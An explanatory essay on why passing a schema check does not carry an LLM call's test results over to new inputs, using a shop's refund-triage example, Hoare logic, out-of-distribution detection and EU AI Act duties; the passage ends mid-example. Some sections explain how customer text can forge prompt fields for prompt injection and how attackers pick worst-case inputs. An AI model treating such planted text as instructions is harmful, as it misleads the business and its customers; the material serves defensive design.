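# What a Schema Check Can and Cannot Guarantee About Inputs to a Language Model

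## Typed interfaces, schemas and preconditions

A typed interface to a language model runs a call only if the input matches a schema. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an input must have, the type of value each field holds, and the limits on those values. The idea comes from ordinary programming, where a function that takes a whole number rejects a word. It suits programs that use a model to make some of their decisions, because the surrounding code can then be written for records of a known structure.

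Calling an input valid, or well-typed, means only that a schema accepts it. A valid input may still be false, irrelevant, or unlike anything the model has processed before. For much ordinary code, we can infer from an input's validity that the code will behave as it did in testing. That inference is unsound for a model call, partly because of the limits on what a schema can express and partly because of what happens to a valid record on its way into the model.

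### A refund call

Suppose an online shop uses a model to triage refund requests. The shop's program fills in a record with five fields, and the model returns "approve", "refer" (to a member of staff) or "deny". Here is a schema for the call in JSON Schema, a widely used notation for describing JSON data. JSON is a text format for structured records.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["reason_code", "currency", "amount",
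               "order_id", "customer_note"],
  "properties": {
    "reason_code":   { "enum": ["damaged", "not_received", "wrong_item",
                                "late", "changed_mind", "other"] },
    "currency":      { "enum": ["GBP", "EUR", "USD", "SEK"] },
    "amount":        { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 500 },
    "order_id":      { "type": "string", "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{8}$" },
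    "customer_note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema allows six reason codes and four currencies. The amount is a whole number from 0 to 500, the order number follows a fixed pattern, and the last line rules out extra fields. The note is free text, so the customer may write anything up to 2,000 characters long.

Before release, the shop's staff tested the call on past requests, all of them in English or German. Four new requests then come in.

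| Field | Over the limit | Ordinary | Contradictory | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reason_code` | damaged | damaged | not_received | damaged |
| `currency` | EUR | GBP | GBP | EUR |
| `amount` | 640 | 45 | 80 | 45 |
| `order_id` | ORD-58213377 | ORD-58213384 | ORD-58213391 | ORD-58213402 |
| `customer_note` | The espresso machine arrived with a cracked tank. | The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. | It came on Tuesday and works well, but we prefer the blue one. | Kahvinkeitin saapui rikkinäisenä, ja lasikannu oli sirpaleina. |
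| Schema check | fails | passes | passes | passes |

The only record that fails is the sensible request about the espresso machine. Any clerk would understand it, and apart from the machine's price it may well look like hundreds of requests in the test set. The contradictory record and the Finnish one both pass, just as the ordinary one does. In the contradictory record, the reason code is for a parcel that never came, but according to the note it came on Tuesday. The Finnish record is coherent and quite possibly true (the coffee maker arrived broken, with the glass jug in pieces), but the shop has no test result for notes in Finnish.

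### What the validator decides

*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a schema as a grammar that picks out a set of documents. A validator is then a program that tests whether a document belongs to the set, and the result is either yes or no.

*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines most of the keywords in the refund schema, some more loosely than a quick reading would suggest. An `enum` value must equal one of the listed choices, and `minimum` and `maximum` are inclusive, so amounts of 0 and 500 both pass. The type `integer` covers any number whose fractional part is zero, so 45.0 also passes. `maxLength` counts characters, and the minimum length is 0 unless the schema's author sets one, so an empty note is valid. If the author forgets the `required` line, no fields are required,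 and a record with no fields would pass.

The `pattern` keyword takes a regular expression, a compact notation for sequences of characters, and accepts any string that contains a match. In the refund schema, ^ and $ anchor the match to the start and end of the string. Without them, "see ORD-58213377 and my three earlier letters" would be a valid order number, and a field that looks strict would accept free text of any length around the order number.

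Some limits come from the design of schema validation, and even a careful schema author cannot avoid them. A validator applies each part of a schema to its own place in the record, independently of the rest. Wright and colleagues chose this design so that validators need not carry information from one part of the document to another. Dusseault and colleagues add that a keyword may accept or reject an input only on the basis of the schema and the input itself. Checks against other data are possible, but the draft does not cover them. ORD-00000000 therefore passes the schema check as an order number even if the shop never issued it.

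JSON Schema has one keyword, `format`, with which an author can label what a string represents, such as a date, an email address or a web address. Wright and colleagues write that "structural validation alone may be insufficient" for an application to use certain values correctly. By default, the validator passes the label along with the value and checks nothing. A programmer can turn checking on, but an implementation may still return "true" for any format without examining the string. An optional stricter mode requires validators to check, but only the syntax, so they aren't expected to find out whether an email address exists. If the shop added a delivery date to its record and labelled it as a date, strict checking would reject the 31st of February but accept a date in 2090. Wright and colleagues recommend leaving `format` as a label and doing the semantic validation in the application.

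Security writers have long distinguished syntactic from semantic validity. OWASP's *C5* (2018), a page of advice from a software security non-profit, defines data as syntactically valid when it has the expected form, such as an account number of exactly four digits. Data is semantically valid when its value is acceptable for the given function and context, such as a start date that comes before the end date. *C5* advises checking syntax and then semantics before using the data for anything. By this standard, the refund schema covers most of the syntactic check and a little of the semantic one.

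### Preconditions and postconditions

To see when a check of form is enough, it helps to have a notation for what a piece of code owes to whoever calls it. The usual one, as Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, recount, goes back to Tony Hoare in 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q}

where C is a command, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. It reads: if P holds when C starts, then Q holds when C has finished. Prasetya and colleagues illustrate it with a function that finds the largest element in a list of whole numbers:

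{ |a| > 0 } findMax(a) { result ∈ a, and result ≥ x for every x in a }

For a function that returns the largest element of a list, the precondition is that the list has at least one element. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no element is larger. Both parts of the postcondition are needed, since a function that returned the smallest element would also satisfy the first.

Under this triple, the caller must supply a non-empty list, and the function must then return the maximum. If the list is empty, the function may do anything, including crash or return 0, and the caller is at fault. Bertrand Meyer, who brought the idea into everyday software development in the early 1990s, called it a "contract."

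A schema can express the whole precondition of findMax by requiring an array of integers with `minItems` set to 1. A programmer who has proved the Hoare triple for findMax has proved it for every non-empty list of integers, so if an input passes the check, we are justified in believing that the answer will be right. This holds regardless of whether the programmer ever tested a similar list, what the numbers represent, or who sent them.

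Binary search finds a value in a list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. It works only if the list is in order. JSON Schema has a keyword for lists without repeats but none for lists in ascending order, so the schema for a binary search must let unsorted lists through. Prasetya and colleagues call such a condition a partial precondition. It accepts every input that a correct program should accept, but also some that the program should reject. A full precondition accepts only the inputs that the program should accept, and all of them. Write S(x) for "x passes the schema" and P(x) for the full precondition. S and P are equivalent for findMax, but for binary search P implies S and S does not imply P, so the order has to be checked outside the validator. A line or two of ordinary code can do this by comparing each element with the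 next.

For a model call, the command itself needs a little unpacking. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, an empirical study of such calls in open-source programs, write it as

C = M(π(x))

Here x is the record, π is the step that renders the record into a prompt, and M is the model that answers the prompt. For the refund call, Q should require that the reply is approve, refer or deny. It should also require that the reply is the one the shop's refund policy calls for, which is the part the shop cares about.

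The postcondition of a model call never holds by construction, as Weng and colleagues observe, so it holds only where the program checks it. The shop's program can easily check that the reply is one of the three words, but not that it is the right one. A program that could recognise the right word could also find it by trying all three, and the shop would not need the model.

Instead of a proof, the shop has a test result showing how often the model made the right decision on past requests. That result supports a claim about requests of the same kind, so the precondition for relying on it has to include a condition on the test distribution, the process that produced the test inputs. It presumably also includes the assumption that the reason code fits what the customer wrote. These are semantic preconditions, meaning conditions on what an input means or where it comes from rather than on its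 shape. The refund schema contains none of them, and schemas mostly have no keywords for expressing them. The schema is a partial precondition for the call, and the missing part is much harder to supply than the missing line in the binary search.

### From record to tokens

Type information is lost during rendering, the π in the formula. This step is easy to overlook because it is usually a few lines of code that join strings.

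The program keeps the record's fields separate in memory. The amount is a number in its own slot, and the note is a string whose start and length the program tracks, so nothing a customer types into the note can alter the amount. To get the currency, the program looks up that field by name.

Next comes a template: a fixed piece of text, written by a developer, with gaps for the values. The program converts each value into characters and puts it in its gap. The number 80 becomes an "8" followed by a "0". For the contradictory record the result might be this:

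```
You triage refund requests for an online shop.
Answer with one word: approve, refer or deny.

reason_code: not_received
currency: GBP
amount: 80
order_id: ORD-58213391
customer_note: It came on Tuesday and works well, but we prefer the blue one.
```

A tokenizer then cuts this single string into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A common word tends to be one token. The tokenizer usually splits an order number into several, at points that depend on the tokenizer and are unrelated to what the digits mean. The model receives only the resulting sequence of numbers. It does not receive the schema unless the developer has included it in the template as text.

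In that sequence, a line break followed by a label and a colon marks the end of the amount and the start of the order number. Customers can type those characters too. If a note contains a line break followed by "amount: 5", the record is still valid, but the rendered text has two lines that begin with "amount:". A program that knew the template could still tell them apart, because the record has only one free-text field and the template puts it last. The model instead bases its answer on what it has learned, from a great many texts, about how texts like this one tend to continue.

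With two free-text fields, even the program could not tell which text came from which field. Suppose the record also has a `seller_note`, which the template prints on the line after the customer's note. In one record the customer writes "late" and the seller writes "x", a line break and "seller_note: y". In another the customer writes "late", a line break and "seller_note: x", and the seller writes "y". The two records produce identical prompts, so no person or machine could tell from the prompt who wrote "x".

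A developer can fix this fault by printing the record as JSON, which puts quotation marks around each string and replaces any line break or quotation mark inside it with an escape code. Different records then produce different texts. The boundaries are still only text, however, and although a JSON parser's code prevents it from confusing the inside of a quoted string with the outside, how reliably a model keeps them separate depends on its training. Some systems mark the boundaries with reserved tokens that a customer cannot produce by typing. This prevents customers from forging a boundary, but how the model treats the boundary still depends on its training.

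Databases have the same problem. OWASP warns that a valid email address may contain a SQL injection attack, a fragment of database code that does harm once a program pastes the address into a query. Parameterised queries are a good remedy because they send the command and the value separately, so the value cannot become part of the command. A model that takes one sequence of tokens has no such separate route, which makes it harder to rule out prompt injection, where the model treats text in the data as an instruction.

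Rendering also brings back differences that validation ignores. Dusseault and colleagues require identical results for inputs that differ only in field order, spacing or trailing zeros, so a validator treats 45 and 45.0 as the same number. Depending on how the program stores the value and how the template prints it, they can reach the model as "45" and "45.0", which are different sequences of tokens. If the testers' records all used the first form and a new supplier's software sends the second, every record still passes the check. Field order can also change without failing the check if the rendering code prints fields in the order they arrive.

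Ordinary code treats field names and choice labels as arbitrary keys, whereas a language model processes them as text. If the shop renamed "changed_mind" to "R5" throughout its program and schema, every conventional function would behave as before. The model's input would change, however, because "changed_mind" is an English phrase for a reason that many refund policies treat less favourably than "damaged". Calling a field `customer_claim` instead of `customer_note` also changes the input. Even field descriptions written for other programmers, which have no effect on what a validator accepts, become part of the input if the template prints them. A developer who tidies up a schema's wording may therefore change the model's behaviour without changing which records are valid.

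Conversely, the validator may use information that the prompt omits. It rejects amounts above 500, but the template above does not print this limit, so the model cannot tell from this prompt that 500 is the maximum or that 480 is close to it.

### Syntax, semantics and what code can settle

Authorities disagree about where to draw the line between syntactic and semantic validation, although the usual examples fall clearly on one side or the other. MDN's *Input validation*, a documentation page for web developers, counts a range check or a list of allowed values as semantic. Guidance from SAP, a business-software company, classes both as syntactic and reserves "semantic" for checks on such things as the status of a business object or dependencies between arguments. JSON Schema's classification is closer to SAP's, since its keywords for ranges and choices belong to a vocabulary for structural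 validation.

An example in MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, shows why the line between syntax and meaning can shift. The word "boat" is syntactically valid because it contains only letters, but it is wrong where the program expects a colour. MITRE presents this as a case of a business rule, a rule about meaning. However, a schema with an `enum` of the permitted colours would also reject "boat". Once someone who knows the colours has listed them, the check only has to compare strings.

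Programmers can extend such checks quite far. The refund schema has a single limit of 500 for all four currencies, although 500 Swedish kronor are worth a small fraction of 500 pounds. This difference is a matter of meaning, but the schema's author can still account for it, because JSON Schema has keywords that apply one part of a schema only if the data matches another part. The schema can't check whether the amount exceeds what the customer paid, because it has no access to the order, but the shop's program can look the order up. MITRE also advises programmers to validate again after they combine data from several sources, because values that are valid individually may break a rule together. For example, two refunds of 300 are each valid amounts, but together they exceed an order of 400. Code can sometimes even check where data came from, since a cryptographic signature can prove who sent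 it.

All of these conditions are semantic in OWASP's sense, and ordinary code can check them all. They have little in common with the question of whether a note in Finnish falls within what the staff tested. The useful distinction for understanding what a typed interface guarantees, or could guarantee with more work, is between conditions that code can decide and conditions that it cannot.

| Condition on the refund record | What can settle it |
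|---|---|
| The amount is a whole number from 0 to 500 | The schema |
| The limit on the amount suits the currency | The schema, with conditional keywords |
| The order exists and cost at least this much | Code with access to the shop's database |
| Refunds on this order do not add up to more than its price | Code with access to the shop's database |
| The shop's own web form produced the record | Code that checks a signature |
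| The note is in English or German | A language detector, with some errors |
| The note agrees with the reason code | A person or another model, with some errors |
| The record resembles the test requests in every way that affects the model | No known procedure |

For the lower rows, a program can always run a classifier and act on the result. It can use a second model to score whether the note contradicts the reason code, and reject the record if the score is above 0.8. The program then establishes only that the score is above 0.8. The score is an estimate of whether the note contradicts the reason code, and somebody has to measure its error rate on some set of inputs, which raises the original problem again for the second model.

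The upper rows don't always provide what one would like, either. For the contradictory record, the shop could skip the note and look at the carrier's log. If the log shows a delivery on Tuesday, code can detect the conflict with "not_received" in a single comparison, without interpreting any prose. But the comparison establishes only that the carrier logged a delivery. Somebody may have stolen the parcel from the doorstep, in which case the log and the reason code are both correct.

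## What it means for an input to fall within tested conditions

The shop would like to say that a new request falls within what the staff tested. This can mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false for the same record.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the staff drew 3,000 of last year's requests at random, ran the call on each, and compared the reply with the decision an experienced colleague thought right. All 3,000 matched. Few real systems would do this well, but a perfect result simplifies the arithmetic. The test distribution, D, is the process that produced this sample: last year's customers filled in last year's web form about last year's stock, and the staff then drew requests at random. Let p be the probability that the call fails on a request drawn from D.

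Each independent test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an upper bound on p, we find the failure rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. The result, 3/n, is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for n above 30. For the shop, it gives 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

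The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than one in twenty such test campaigns would finish without a failure. The bound doesn't predict the failure rate, so a shop with 200,000 requests a year has no reason to expect 200 wrong decisions. The true number could be far lower, or it could be higher if the sample missed failures by chance. One failure among the 3,000 would have raised the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630.

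The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is only right if the tests are independent. If the staff had written ten paraphrases of each of 300 real notes, and the model tended to get all ten right or all ten wrong, they would have something closer to 300 tests than 3,000, and a bound closer to 1 in 100. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also assumes independence in its statistical model. It limits that statistical model to uses where each task starts in a fresh session, because memory or tool use makes one outcome depend on earlier ones. The refund call meets that condition if the program sends each request separately.

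The bound also depends on D, the distribution of inputs. Software reliability engineers define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. They describe the environment with an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs the software receives in use. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stress, the same software can be reliable under one pattern of use but not another. So "fails less than once in 1,000 requests" is a claim about both the call and D.

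It is also a claim about an average. Suppose one request in 5,000 under D mentions a gift voucher, and the model gets all of those wrong and every other request right. A sample of 3,000 has about a 55% chance of containing none of them, in which case the staff would see a perfect score.

### Four meanings of "covered"

The left-hand column lists four things someone may mean by saying that the tests cover an input. The other columns show how each meaning applies to the three requests that passed the refund schema.

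| Meaning of "covered" | Ordinary (cracked kettle lid) | Contradictory ("not received", but it came on Tuesday) | Finnish (broken coffee maker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff tested this very record | No | No | No |
| It resembles records they tested | Yes, on any sensible measure | Field by field, yes; as a combination, perhaps not | In meaning, yes; in wording, no |
| The process behind the tests produced it | Probably | Depends on how the mismatch arose | Depends on who wrote it |
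| Somebody proved the behaviour for a region that contains it | No | No | No |

Under the strictest meaning, the tests cover no new request, since every order has its own number. Ignoring the number doesn't help much, because customers using only the 95 printable characters of basic English text could still write more than 10³⁹⁵⁵ different notes of the maximum length. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that, for image classifiers, only the training samples themselves are unambiguously "in" the training distribution.

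Most people take "within tested conditions" to mean resembling the tested inputs. That seems fine for the kettle, but resemblance has no clear cutoff. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the pictures marks the step at which they stop resembling the originals. Resemblance is also useful to the shop only if the model treats similar records similarly. The contradictory record shows why that matters, because changing its reason code to "changed_mind" would alter only one field but remove the difficulty.

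The third meaning concerns how the record was produced. Customers sometimes pick the wrong line in a drop-down menu. If the contradictory record arose that way, D could have produced it, and last year's sample may well include a few like it. But suppose a redesign of the form last week left "not_received" selected by default. Then the same record, from the same customers, comes from a process that the staff never tested.

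The 3,000 requests were all in English or German. If the staff did not filter by language, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that requests in all other languages together make up less than about 1 in 1,000 of D. A Finn living in Berlin could have written the Finnish note last year, in which case the tested process covers it. Even then, the model could fail on every Finnish note and the 1 in 1,000 bound would still hold. If the shop has just opened a branch in Helsinki, the process is new and the test result does not apply to it.

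Of the four meanings, only this third one connects a new record to the failure rate the staff measured. It still doesn't guarantee that any particular record will be handled correctly, so the ordinary kettle request may be one of the rare failures.

A proof would give a stronger guarantee than testing, as it does for findMax, but nobody has proved that the model applies the refund policy correctly to any interesting set of notes. The shop can prove a weaker property. If its code replaces every reply other than the three permitted words with "refer", the rest of the program always receives one of those three words for every valid record, including the Finnish one.

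### Why one value cannot show where it came from

Whether a value came from a given distribution depends on the process that produced it, so inspecting the value alone cannot establish this. An honest customer can produce the kettle record, x, through the shop's form. So can a group of fraudsters who collect notes that have earned refunds and submit them with their own order numbers. A check that reads only x must return the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A better check that still reads only x has the same problem, because x does not contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

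Theorists describe this using a distribution's support, roughly the set of values it can produce. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection of values from another distribution is impossible in general when the two supports overlap, but it also covers special cases in which detection can be learned. One of those cases requires a minimum distance between the supports, which an online shop can't assume when fraudsters choose some of the inputs.

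One could object that an input's origin shouldn't matter, because the model, like the schema check, receives only x (after rendering) and will respond to it in the same way whoever sent it.

One reason is that the right reply can depend on facts outside the record. If the fraudsters' kettles are intact, "approve" is now the wrong answer to this text, even though it was correct throughout the tests. The other reason applies even when the record contains everything needed to determine the right reply. The staff have never seen the model's answer to this record, so they can infer something about that answer from the tests only if the record belongs to the population they sampled.

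Researchers have tried to classify single inputs as inside or outside a distribution, but their definitions differ. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives two, one based on where a sample was drawn from and the other on whether the model can, or is meant to, generalise to it. Guérin and colleagues would ignore origin and ask whether the model is wrong about the input. A safety engineer wants to know this, but answering it for the refund call requires already knowing the right decision. They also describe a less ambiguous definition, under which a set of inputs is outside the distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. That definition does not apply to a single sample.

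### How much an improbable value proves

Inspection can sometimes show that a value did not come from D, but it can never show that a value did. If the staff had kept only English and German requests for the tests, D could not produce a note in Finnish, so anyone who saw such a note could exclude it immediately. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) likewise defines an outlier as a sample that the distribution cannot generate.

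Most cases are less clear, and there the reply needs an alternative to compare with. Let E be another process that might have produced x, and write D(x) and E(x) for the probability that each produces it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of E over D, after seeing x = odds before × E(x)/D(x)

Suppose nine in ten notes from the Helsinki branch are in Finnish, compared with at most one in 1,000 under D. Learning that a note is in Finnish then multiplies the odds that it came from the branch rather than from D by at least 900, so even one note is strong evidence. For the fraudsters' copied note, the multiplier may be close to 1, in which case inspecting the note provides almost no evidence of its source.

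A low probability means very little without an alternative to compare it with. If a note has 30 words and each had, on average, a one in 100 chance of coming next, the probability of the whole note is 10⁻⁶⁰. Almost everything customers write is extremely improbable as an exact string, so an alarm triggered by low probability alone would go off for almost every ordinary note.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect model of D would not solve this problem. The usual method picks a region that holds, say, 95% of the probability and treats everything outside it as an outlier, but infinitely many regions hold 95%. On a bell curve, one could discard the tails or a thin slice from the middle. The region with the highest density seems a natural choice, but which region that is can depend on the scale used to express the data.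 Changing the scale stretches some parts and squeezes others, which can completely change how points rank by density even though the data carry the same information.

Their argument is about continuous inputs. Text is discrete, and re-encoding a note does not change its probability, but someone still has to make a related choice about which event to measure. The Finnish record is an instance of "this exact note", "a note in Finnish" and "a complaint about a broken coffee maker", which have very different probabilities under D. It is strange as a note in Finnish but not as a complaint about a broken coffee maker.

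Some changes can be detected only by checking many records together. The refund schema accepts an empty note, and the empty note may well be the most common one under D. If 500 empty notes arrive in an hour, something has clearly changed, perhaps because a form broke, even though no single note is unusual.

### How other fields write the condition down

Engineers of automated vehicles have the same problem and deal with it by listing the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls these conditions the system's operational design domain. The list may include road types, places, weather, times of day and features of the traffic. A manufacturer might specify motorways with a physical barrier, in daylight, without snow, at up to 60 km/h. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has adapted the term for machine-learning components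 in aircraft. For a camera system that finds runways, the list could give ranges for distance, approach angle and visibility.

These conditions apply to the circumstances that produce an input. The car checks its map, its speed and its rain sensor, so no one has to decide whether a particular camera frame is "in distribution". This works because engineers know fairly well which physical quantities affect a camera, and instruments can measure many of them. There are still gaps, because a list of road and weather conditions will not include every object that might lie on the road.

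The EU's AI Act imposes a condition of this kind on high-risk systems. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, to the extent they control the input data, to ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". A shop's refund triage is probably not high-risk, but a call that screened job applications through the same sort of interface could well be.

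The duty to use representative data rightly concerns the dataset as a whole, so nobody could comply by inspecting records one at a time. But the standard is the system's intended purpose, which may be broader than the tests. If a provider intends a tool to screen applicants across the EU but tests it only on English applications, Finnish applications fit the intended purpose but fall outside the tested conditions.

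A deployer who wants to close that gap depends on what the provider discloses. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy against which the provider tested the system and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also include "specifications for the input data", or other relevant information about the training, validation and test sets. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an online compliance guide, interprets these specifications as the "expected input data schema" and lists it alongside information about the data sets. If a provider disclosed only the schema, the deployer would know which records the system accepts but not which ones anyone had tested.

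These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later. It does not change the wording of Articles 13 and 26. The Commission must still write guidelines on both, which might eventually explain what "sufficiently" representative means. The draft guidance of May 2026 covered only which systems count as high-risk, with guidance on the duties still to follow, according to Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026).

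### Why text resists such a list

The shop could write an operational design domain for its refund call, limiting it to requests from its own web form, about household goods, for at most 500, with notes in English or German. This would be worth doing because it would exclude the Finnish note, and the staff would have to ask whether the redesigned form is still the form they tested. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) uses a similar example, in which a system fails silently because of its makers' unstated assumption that users would speak English. Writing the assumption down at least gives somebody a chance to notice when it stops being true.

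The list can't divide up the notes within those limits. Speed and rainfall have units, but similarity between texts has no agreed measure. "The lid was cracked" and "The lid was not cracked" differ by one short word but require opposite decisions. The Finnish note shares almost no words with the kettle note but makes nearly the same complaint. A measure based on spelling gets both pairs wrong for the shop's purposes. One based on meaning does better, but might miss a change of tone or layout that affects the model. The shop needs a measure along which the model's errors vary smoothly, but finding it would take much of the testing that the measure was supposed to save.

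Research on images shows that a reasonable measure of whether an input is unfamiliar can do little better than guessing. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. They then used distance in the network's internal features to pick out pictures of dogs, which it had never seen. The score was 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, because the features the network had learned for separating cats from trucks didn't separate cats from dogs. With larger networks, they also found that the features that best detected one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. The right measure therefore depended on which unfamiliar inputs would arrive, and users don't know that in advance. These results are about images, but there is no obvious reason why text would be easier.

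The other obstacle is that test sets are rarely described precisely enough to show what they cover. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for comparing models, represents a distribution only implicitly. They found that two earlier statistical frameworks for evaluating language models assume that the data represent an operational profile, but neither framework defines one. The resulting error bars therefore describe uncertainty about a rate without specifying the population it applies to.

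Better labels would help up to a point. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, records details such as the subject area, the language of the tasks, how answers are scored, and whether the material came from people, models or programs. For the shop's tests, the entries would be retail refunds, English and German, comparison with a colleague's decision, and notes by real customers. The language entry alone would exclude the Finnish note. The contradictory record fits every entry, so the staff would still not know whether the model had ever been tested on a request in which a customer reported a parcel missing and also said it came on Tuesday.

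## Why passing a type check does not carry test results over

The shop has a clean test run and a working schema check, and it is tempting to combine them like this:

1. The call rarely failed on requests drawn from D.
2. This request passes the schema.
3. Therefore the call will do as well on this request as it did in the tests.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Let U be the process that produces the requests the shop receives in use. To reach the conclusion, the shop also needs to know that the call fails no more often on requests from U than on requests from D. Once we add that premise, the argument no longer needs the schema check, because the conclusion follows from the first premise and the new one. The check can therefore support the conclusion only if passing it is a reason to believe the new premise.

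Write f(x) for the probability that the call fails on record x. It is a probability because many programs have the model pick its words partly at random, so the same record can get different replies. The failure rates in testing and in use are then

R_D = Σ D(x) · f(x)

R_U = Σ U(x) · f(x)

where both sums run over the valid records. The schema check guarantees that no invalid record contributes to R_U. It has no effect on f, or on how U spreads its probability over the records that remain. Since R_U is a weighted average of f, it can lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest value of f in the type. If there is one valid record that the model always gets right and another that it always gets wrong, then any failure rate from 0 to 100% is compatible with every request passing the check.

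Passing the check can be weak evidence that a request came from a familiar source. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the request came from D rather than another process E by D's pass rate divided by E's. If D always produces valid records and E is a faulty program that sends malformed ones half the time, the odds double. But the fraudsters and the Helsinki customers use the shop's own form, which produces only valid records, so the ratio is 1 and passing leaves the odds unchanged.

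### Claims about every value

A type check justifies a claim about the model's behaviour on an input x only if we already know that the claim holds for every value of the type, because the check shows only that x is one of those values. If the claim is false for some value v of the type, v still passes the check.

The proof for findMax meets this condition, and so does the shop's guarantee that the rest of its program receives one of three words. The claim that "the model makes the right decision at least 999 times in 1,000" does not, because it describes an average over D. Almost all of D's probability falls on a tiny part of the type, so the average can be excellent even if the model fails on most valid records. The shop may have other evidence, such as good reason to think that its customers and its form haven't changed. That evidence would justify applying the test result to new requests,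 but the schema check adds nothing to it.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) make both sorts of claim about the same system. They define a small programming language for agents, which are programs in which a model plans steps and calls tools. Every value in the language carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and when the interpreter computes one value from others, it passes their labels on to the result. They prove that labelled data cannot influence results that lack the label, apart from what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and a variant of it holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The guarantee therefore does not depend on whether the inputs resemble tested ones.

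They also ran an agent written in the language through a benchmark of 1,296 attacks, and it resisted all but two. That is a good result, but the rate was measured on the benchmark's attacks and doesn't carry over to a new attack just because the new attack is well-formed. The theorem is about where information can flow, so a program can satisfy it and still refund the wrong customer.

### How much worse the call can do in use

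The missing premise asks for a failure rate in use no higher than the one in testing. A weaker premise gives a weaker conclusion, which may still be useful. Suppose the shop can't show that U equals D but does know that no record is more than w times as probable under U as under D. We can multiply and divide each term of R_U by D(x):

R_U = Σ D(x) · [U(x)/D(x)] · f(x)

Each ratio in brackets is at most w, so

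R_U ≤ w · Σ D(x) · f(x) = w · R_D

The failure rate in use is therefore at most w times the failure rate under D. If no request becomes more than twice as common, the failure rate can at most double. Machine-learning researchers use the same identity when they train a model on one distribution and apply it to another. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) calls the ratio of the two distributions "a central quantity" in the study of such shifts.

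The derivation uses the same f in both sums, so it assumes that a record is as likely to fail in use as it was in testing. The fraudsters break this assumption, because the right answer to a note changes when they copy it. The bound therefore does not apply to them, even if they copy notes in the same proportions as honest customers wrote them and w is close to 1.

The other assumption is that D(x) is above zero wherever U(x) is. If D never produces a record, its ratio is undefined, and no test on D can limit how often the call fails on it. Let u be the share of requests in use that D could not have produced, and w′ the largest ratio among the rest. The best we can then say is

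R_U ≤ w′ · R_D + u

If D contains no Finnish notes and 5% of the shop's requests are now in Finnish, from Helsinki, failures on those notes could raise the failure rate by as much as five percentage points, no matter how many English and German tests the staff ran.

Strictly speaking, every request to the refund call has this problem. Last year's customers could not have sent this year's order numbers, so D gives every new record a probability of zero. To get a usable bound, the shop has to group records, for instance by language and reason code, and compare the groups' probabilities. This works if the failure rate within each group is the same in use as it was in testing. That is another empirical premise, and its plausibility depends on how well the shop chose the groups.

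An adversary makes the bound useless even where it applies. If someone who wants a bad refund finds the valid record on which the model fails most often, he can send that record every time. U then puts all its probability on that record, and the failure rate in use is the highest value of f in the type. The bound still holds, but w is now 1/D(x). For a 30-word note whose exact text has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, w is 10⁶⁰, so even a thousandfold increase in testing makes no practical difference.

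### An example with Portuguese notes

Consider a different shop with the same schema, where one request in 1,000 under D has a note in Portuguese. (All the numbers here are invented.) The model gets 40% of the Portuguese requests wrong and never fails on any other. The failure rate under D is

R_D = 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004

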